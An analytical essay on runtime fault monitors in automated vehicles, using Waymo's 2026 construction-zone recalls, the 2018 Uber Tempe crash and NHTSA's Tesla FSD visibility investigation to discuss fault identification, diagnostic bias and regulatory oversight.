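A poor monitor barely helps. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the TRIM monitor flagged about 79% of all frames, so reviewing its flagged frames would turn up only 1.2 times as many frames with a miss as reviewing the same number of random ones.

The gain comes entirely from detection, because the labellers need only a flag to know which clips to open. Identification helps sort the clips. A company could send suspected lidar faults to its lidar engineers, or keep a few hundred examples of each failure mode instead of filling its storage with the most common one. Mistaken diagnoses matter less here than they do for a controller, because an engineer can correct them after seeing the recording.

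The company should also keep a random sample of the clips that the monitor did not flag. If the monitor only compares the camera and lidar lists, it won't flag a pedestrian missing from both. The company also needs the sample to estimate how many faults the monitor misses.

Runtime counts could form part of a formal argument for safety. According to Antonante and colleagues, UL 4600, a standard for highly autonomous vehicles, requires a comprehensive safety case backed by evidence but doesn't prescribe any particular technology. A designer could therefore support a claim about missed pedestrians with a monitor's records, labelled recordings or both. If the evidence came from a monitor, the designer would have to show how often the monitor was wrong.

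### Statistics from a rule that always picks the camera

The ranked baseline in the Apollo experiment marked the camera list as wrong in every disagreement, so designers cannot use it to find out whether the camera really is the weakest source.

Suppose the camera and lidar lists disagree 1,000 times, and the lidar is wrong in 600 of those cases. The rule records every disagreement as a camera fault, so it counts 1,000 camera faults and no lidar faults. The company retrains the camera-based detector and halves its mistakes, from 400 to 200. The recorded camera faults fall from 1,000 to 800, so a 50% improvement looks like 20%. Managers might conclude that the camera needs more work, while the lidar's 600 faults remain.

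Less extreme biases can be corrected. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the camera is really wrong, and assume that exactly one list is wrong each time. Let a be the probability that the monitor picks the camera when the camera is wrong, and b the probability that it picks the camera when the lidar is wrong. The camera's share of the recorded faults is then

s = aq + b(1 − q), so q = (s − b) / (a − b).

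Suppose a diagnostic rule attributes 90% of camera faults (a = 0.9) and 30% of lidar faults (b = 0.3) to the camera. If the camera causes 40% of all faults (q = 0.4) and the lidar causes the other 60%, the rule will attribute 54% of faults to the camera, making it appear to be the worse sensor. An engineer who knows a and b can recover the camera's true share as (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4. If the rule always picks the camera, a and b are both 1, so the denominator is zero and q cannot be calculated from any amount of data.

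To estimate a and b, engineers have to label a random sample of disagreements. Estimates made on dry days may not hold in rain, and the correction magnifies errors in s when a and b are close. If they differ by only 0.1, an error of 0.02 in s becomes an error of 0.2 in q.

A probabilistic monitor can have the same bias. In the earlier example, where the camera was at fault with probability 0.7 and the lidar with probability 0.3, a monitor that reports the most probable fault would report a camera fault every time. If it recorded the probabilities instead and had no other evidence, 1,000 disagreements would add up to 700 camera faults and 300 lidar faults whatever really happened, because the totals would only reflect the assumed probabilities. If engineers then used those totals to set the monitor's new prior probabilities, the data would appear to confirm the assumption. Engineers should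 at least store the individual test results so that they can repeat the diagnosis later with different assumptions.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall of June 2026

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the system wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

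If a vehicle fails to recognise a construction zone, the fault is in perception, or perhaps in the map if the closure was planned in advance. If it recognises the zone but gives it too little weight against other hazards, the fault is in planning, and better perception would not correct it.

Waymo described thirteen incidents. In six, in Phoenix in April, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure, and the "and/or" explanation (failed recognition, wrong prioritisation or both) applies to these. Failed recognition therefore contributed to between six and thirteen of the incidents, and wrong prioritisation to between zero and seven. An outsider using these figures to divide engineering effort could justify devoting nearly all of it to recognition or splitting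 it about equally.

The cars' behaviour doesn't show which component was wrong either. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger says he saw construction signs and lights as his car sped up. A car might speed up because it had not recognised the zone, or to get away from something else.

Waymo's engineers may well know more than the company published. According to the recall report, Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviewed the April incidents and restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes. After the May incidents, the committee restricted freeway driving again until Waymo could identify and address the root causes. The company's Safety Board then asked for more information and decided on a recall. But Waymo left the field for the cause blank in both the original report and the amended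 version that NHTSA published in July.

Offline analysis should be enough for thirteen known incidents. An engineer could check each recording to see whether the perception output contained the construction zone before the car entered it. If it did, the fault is most likely in the planner. A runtime monitor would be more useful for finding unreported cases, such as a car that failed to recognise a closure but happened to be in another lane.

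Waymo was more specific in an earlier recall, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Since the cars had detected the flooding, the obvious place for designers to start looking for the fault is in how the cars respond to it.

### The remedy and the incidents that followed

The amended report describes a remedy for both kinds of fault. Waymo improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. It also made operational changes to keep cars out of planned closures. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

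Changing both parts was sensible if Waymo could not tell which was responsible, or if both were. But if incidents stop, nobody can say which change worked, and if they continue, either change may have been inadequate. The lower speed is a useful extra precaution, but it also depends on detecting the zone.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the incidents continued, with eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, but no collisions or injuries. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It had no final remedy and took its cars off freeways in the meantime. California's regulator had already barred them from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the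 regulator said the latest incidents came after corrective action for those in May.

The June remedy did not end the problem, but the NHTSA filings from June and July do not establish whether it addressed the cause. They describe what Waymo changed but not what caused the incidents, so there is no identified cause to compare with the later failures. The new software may have been no better at recognising closures, or it may have recognised them and still planned badly. The autumn incidents may also have had a new cause, since the November recall includes sixth-generation systems and the June recall did not.

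The incident counts alone don't show whether the remedy reduced the rate of incidents. Waymo listed thirteen over 38 days in the spring, and Rivers reports eleven over 40 days in the autumn, but the spring list was incomplete and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of that time. Comparing the rates would require the number of freeway miles or, better still, the number of closures the cars encountered.

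A more specific description of a fault does not guarantee that the remedy will work. Waymo described cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had evidently responded to the bus at first, so engineers can narrow their search to what happened next. Yet most of the violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The cars may have lost track of the bus's signals, or recognised them and wrongly decided to go. Engineers would have to know which before they could tell whether the update had changed the right part of the software.

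## Why regulators and investigators need to know which component was wrong

Waymo's engineers can replay their own recordings to find out whether a car lost track of a school bus's signals or recognised them and drove on anyway, but a regulator has to ask the company. Antonante and colleagues argue that a regulator who knew which faults had occurred could trace the steps that led to an accident, and perhaps determine who was responsible. The claim about responsibility is much harder to defend. Regulators also do a lot of work when no accident has happened.

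### Approving, overseeing and investigating

| Task | Question | Component-level information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a system | Is it safe enough to allow on the road? | Which faults the monitor can identify, how often it is wrong, and how the car responds to each |
| Overseeing a fleet | Is the same thing going wrong in many cars? | How often each fault occurs, by software version and driving conditions |
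| Investigating a crash | What happened in this car? | When each module went wrong, and in what order |

An agency that approves systems can ask a company to create specific faults. For instance, it could have the company cover one camera on a test track, then check that the monitor identifies that camera and not the lidar. The result would be stronger evidence than a calculated diagnosability, which a designer can raise just by assuming better diagnostic tests.

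To oversee fleets, regulators need fault counts that are comparable between companies. If one company attributes every pedestrian missing from the fused list to a detector and another attributes them all to sensor fusion, their counts will differ even if their cars make identical mistakes.

An investigator usually has a lot of data about a single event, but it is hard to separate the source of an error from its effects. The labels in the Apollo experiment did not distinguish between the two.

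Companies needed very little approval to test automated cars when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), federal guidance invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require one or provide a way to evaluate it. Arizona asked for a written statement only from companies testing with nobody in the vehicle. They had to confirm, among other things, that a car could reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system failed, but the state had no process for checking this. Uber had an operator in the car, so it submitted nothing. One NTSB recommendation after the crash, repeated in NHTSA's reply (2020), was a federal requirement for companies that test developmental systems.

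### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 72 km/h along a lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crossing. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from data that Uber supplied:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
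| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all the rest) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
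| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h and killed her.

The system detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. But whenever her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. None of these predictions was that she would cross the road in front of the car.

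Even labeling her correctly might not have been enough, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently. It defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a deceleration that changed faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision. In this case it would not, so the car did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

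The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each problem mattered. At 72 km/h, a car that keeps within Uber's two limits needs about 42 metres to stop. When the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. A correct prediction at that moment would have let the car stop in time without exceeding those limits.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Removing the one-second delay but keeping the limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 km/h to perhaps 50 or 55, although the delay is probably the most alarming item in the timeline. If the limits had been removed as well, the car might almost have stopped. The police estimated that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres plus the distance travelled before the brakes responded.

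### Why "perception failed" is too coarse

Uber changed several parts of the system after the crash:

| Problem | Where it arose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Perception | Newer software classified the pedestrian correctly in a simulation, 4.5 seconds before impact |
| The software ignored earlier positions after each change | Between perception and prediction | It now uses them |
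| The software did not expect her to cross there | Prediction | It can now predict such crossings |
| Braking was delayed and limited | Planning | No delay, a higher limit on how fast deceleration can change, and hard braking even if it only softens an impact |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Integration of the two systems | It now stays on |

The finding "perception failed" describes the first row of the table and arguably the second. It would also describe a failed lidar, a dirty lens or a pedestrian whom no sensor detected, and none of these would call for the changes in the table. An investigator who accepted that finding might have recommended a better classifier. But the NTSB considered classifying objects difficult for any automated driving system, and said Uber should have expected mistakes and added other safeguards.

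When Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. But the newer software, like Waymo's remedy for construction zones, combined several changes, so the simulation doesn't show which of them prevented the crash. Replaying the crash with the old software and only the pedestrian's earlier positions restored would give better evidence of the cause.

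Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, which may have been true of the hardware. But a test that checked whether an object kept the same class from one moment to the next would have failed repeatedly from about 3.8 seconds before impact, about a second and a half before the car's last chance to stop within its limits. A runtime record of identified faults would then have contained a misclassification in the lidar-based output while the car could still act on it.

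The same record might have left out the discarded positions, because the software was working as its designers intended. Catching that fault would have required a test that compared predicted positions with later ones. After two seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second is 2.8 metres from where she would be if she had stayed still as predicted, which is enough to fail a test with a 2.5-metre limit. But the test would need to track her as the same object throughout, which the software did not do.

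A record for each module could also have shown whether the camera-based detection was late, which an engineer would want to know when deciding which sensor needed work. The NTSB's analysis states that lidar, radar and camera detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but its timeline gives 5.6 seconds for the radar and 5.2 for the lidar, and does not mention a camera detection. In the video from the car's forward camera, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The timeline lists only changes in classification and predicted path, so it may omit a camera detection, and a reader cannot tell whether there was a late one.

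A runtime monitor would probably have helped most before the crash. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. A record of unstable classifications from those trips could have revealed the problem before it hurt anyone. The NTSB reconstructed the crash itself without a runtime monitor.

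### Tesla's cameras and the software that checks them

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) after four crashes in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that needs a human ready to take over. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded.

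NHTSA's investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), is mainly about whether a runtime monitor works. The alleged defect is that the monitor fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A camera that performs badly in fog would not by itself be that defect, since the driver could take over if the warning came in time.

NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses showed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

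On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the next stage. By then it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. The estimated number of vehicles rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754, according to an NHTSA summary (2026). No recall appears to have followed by mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

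Tesla began developing an update to the degradation monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, and apparently would not have affected the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

A driver needs to know only that a fault has occurred. If glare blinds both the driver and the car, the driver has to take the wheel whichever camera is affected. NHTSA also needs to know which component was wrong, because several faults could produce the same late warning. Suppose fog comes into view eight seconds before a crash. If the monitor takes six seconds to recognise it and another second to issue an alert, the driver has one second left. The driver also has one second left if recognition takes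 one second and the alert takes six. A better monitor would fix the first problem, and a better rule for issuing alerts would fix the second.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks separately how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long it takes to disengage. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

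NHTSA also asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, correct non-alarms and missed alarms for two versions of the monitor. Overall accuracy could hide the missed alarms, as it hid missed faults in the Apollo experiment. Another question is whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility led the system to miss more real hazards. The agency also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who does not notice the alert gets no benefit from the monitor, even if it detects every degraded camera.

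In a camera-only system, the monitor has to detect bad images mostly from the images themselves. If glare hides a vehicle, there is no radar detection to show that the cameras missed it. NHTSA has asked Tesla what role each sensor has played in every version of the system since 2020, and has requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August.

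### A duty to detect is not a duty to identify

Arizona's written statement for driverless tests in effect created a duty to detect failures. A car that must stop safely when its driving system can no longer drive has to recognise that this has happened, but it need not know why. Even this duty would have made no difference in Tempe, because the software there recorded no failure. NHTSA's case against Tesla also rests on detection, but there detection should lead to a timely warning to the driver rather than a safe stop.

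The closest thing to a duty to identify the faulty component applies to companies after an incident. Under section 30166 of Title 49 of the US Code, NHTSA can demand documents, data and explanations. A company that does not respond fully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether a newer camera technique would have improved detection in each crash, and to explain why if it could not. This request calls for a diagnosis, but one made by engineers, who had almost six weeks to reply.

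In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks whether the company intends to file a recall under section 30118 for each change related to the alleged defect and, if not, for its technical or legal reasons. The question is sensible because Tesla can update its cars remotely, so a defect could otherwise disappear without anyone outside the company learning what it was. But recall law lets a company describe a defect as a behaviour, such as failing to respond to smoke, without naming the faulty component. Zoox and Waymo both left the field for the cause blank, and NHTSA published their filings anyway.

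Companies have a separate federal duty to report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Such reports prompted the Tesla investigation, but the agency lists report numbers for only seven of the nine crashes. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A crash report can start an investigation without identifying any component, but a company has to know that its software was engaged before it can report the crash properly.

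None of these powers can recover data that a car never stored. In its letter, NHTSA could ask only for the "available" logs and video from each crash. A duty to record therefore has to apply before the crash.

A realistic rule would require the car to detect listed faults within a stated time and store the test results. The company would then have to investigate the cause and state how certain it was. Requiring every car to identify its faulty component while driving would be a mistake. When a car has only two sources of information and they disagree, no software can determine with certainty which is wrong, and a legal duty to name one would encourage a confident guess.

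### Could regulators judge behaviour alone?

A regulator could require that cars not hit pedestrians, without specifying how. Such a rule has advantages, because it would apply equally to modular software and to a single end-to-end network, and a company could not satisfy it just by presenting a diagram of its system.

Behavioural tests can also be informative, and they don't require anyone to inspect the software. After the Tempe crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research drove a standard Volvo of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in its car, was on for the test, and the Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

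But Uber's earlier record shows how little a vehicle's behaviour can reveal about faults in its software. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test vehicle in 33 of them. The test vehicle struck a bent bollard in one and a parked car in another, and passing pedestrians vandalised it in the other two. A regulator reading this list would have had no reason to suspect that the software could not track a person crossing a road.

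A car's behaviour can also be misleading in a single crash. According to the NTSB, the Uber car had started slowing for a right turn at the next junction. Its drop from 72 to 63 km/h in the last two and a half seconds could be mistaken for a late attempt to avoid the pedestrian.

The objection is strongest for approval, where a regulator can set the scenarios and watch the result. It is weaker for oversight, because someone may already have died by the time dangerous behaviour shows up in a crash record.

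### Would full logs be enough?

One objection to runtime diagnosis is that investigators with full recordings can replay a crash, as designers replay a drive, and diagnose the fault better than the car could. The Tempe investigation supports this objection, since the NTSB produced a detailed timeline without any runtime diagnosis.

A full record is hard to keep. The Volvo's own control modules recorded only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and the module for its driver-assistance systems recorded nothing about them because they were off. A company can store far more, but it has to decide in advance what to keep and for how long. Uber had equipped a small test fleet to record almost everything, but millions of private cars would produce too much sensor data to keep all of it.

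Test results, by contrast, take up almost no space. The Apollo monitor produced eighteen PASS or FAIL results every 0.3 seconds, which is 60 bits per second, or about 27 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, results from the roughly 450,000 hours of California test driving discussed earlier would fit in about 12 gigabytes. A car could keep all its test results and save sensor data only from around the failures.

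Investigators need the car to have run fault-detection tests and stored the results, particularly for uneventful trips that nobody would otherwise have recorded. They do not need the car's own conclusion about which component failed, and may be better off working that out themselves.

### The manufacturer's monitor as a witness

A company designs its own monitor, chooses which failure modes it covers and sets the thresholds. If regulators count the faults the company identifies, it can look safer by identifying fewer. It can also influence who gets blamed. Suppose a supplier makes the camera and the car company writes the fusion software. A monitor that marks the camera as faulty in every disagreement, as the ranked baseline did when the camera and lidar disagreed, would favor the car company over the supplier.

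The Tempe investigation depended heavily on the companies involved. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the driving system: an NTSB investigator as chairman, a senior manager from Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied the summary of events and the playback that the NTSB used to build its timeline, so the account of what the software perceived came from the company that wrote the software. The investigators probably had no alternative, because few people outside Uber could have interpreted the data.

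The NTSB checked what it could against other sources. Speed and other vehicle data from Uber's system agreed with the records in Volvo's control modules. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such interaction, and a video service's records showed that her phone had been streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB had no comparable source for the perception data, so it could not independently confirm that the lidar-based software had labelled the pedestrian as a bicycle.

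An investigator should therefore treat a monitor's diagnosis as a claim by the manufacturer and ask for the evidence behind it. With the raw test results, the definition of each test and some of the original sensor data, an outside laboratory could repeat the diagnosis. It could also add known faults to recordings and check whether the monitor identified them. NHTSA's requests in its letter to Tesla would partly allow this kind of checking. The agency asks for the modification history of documents and for ten randomly selected examples from the training data for each condition that triggers the monitor, though Tesla would still select the examples itself.

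A company could adapt an explanation written after a crash to suit what happened, but it could not do this with a record made before anyone knew there would be a crash, provided that the storage reveals any later changes. The record may still be biased, but an investigator can measure the bias if it is consistent.

### A technical cause does not settle responsibility

Even if a perfectly reliable monitor had recorded that the Uber car misclassified the pedestrian, that record would not have settled who was responsible. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address their complacency, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB did not name a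 faulty module in that statement, although in its findings it criticised how Uber managed the system's limitations.

The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault either. Its purpose is to prevent further accidents, and federal law bars the use of any part of its accident reports as evidence in a civil action for damages.

Responsibility depends even less on the software when a human is supposed to be supervising it. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but nobody had independently confirmed this. The highway patrol said that driver-assistance technology does not relieve drivers of responsibility. If investigators confirm his account from the logs, they could then identify the fault that led the car past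 the cones, but he might still be responsible because he was asleep.

Antonante and colleagues claim too much if they mean that identifying a fault determines responsibility. The best defence of their claim is that identifying the fault narrows the search for whoever could have prevented the crash. For example, Uber had arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Once investigators know which safeguard was missing, they can ask who removed it, why, and whether anything replaced it.

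Those answers come from people and documents. Investigators found that Uber's training programme taught operators to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from marked crossings, although its software did not account for this. The training is strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the danger.
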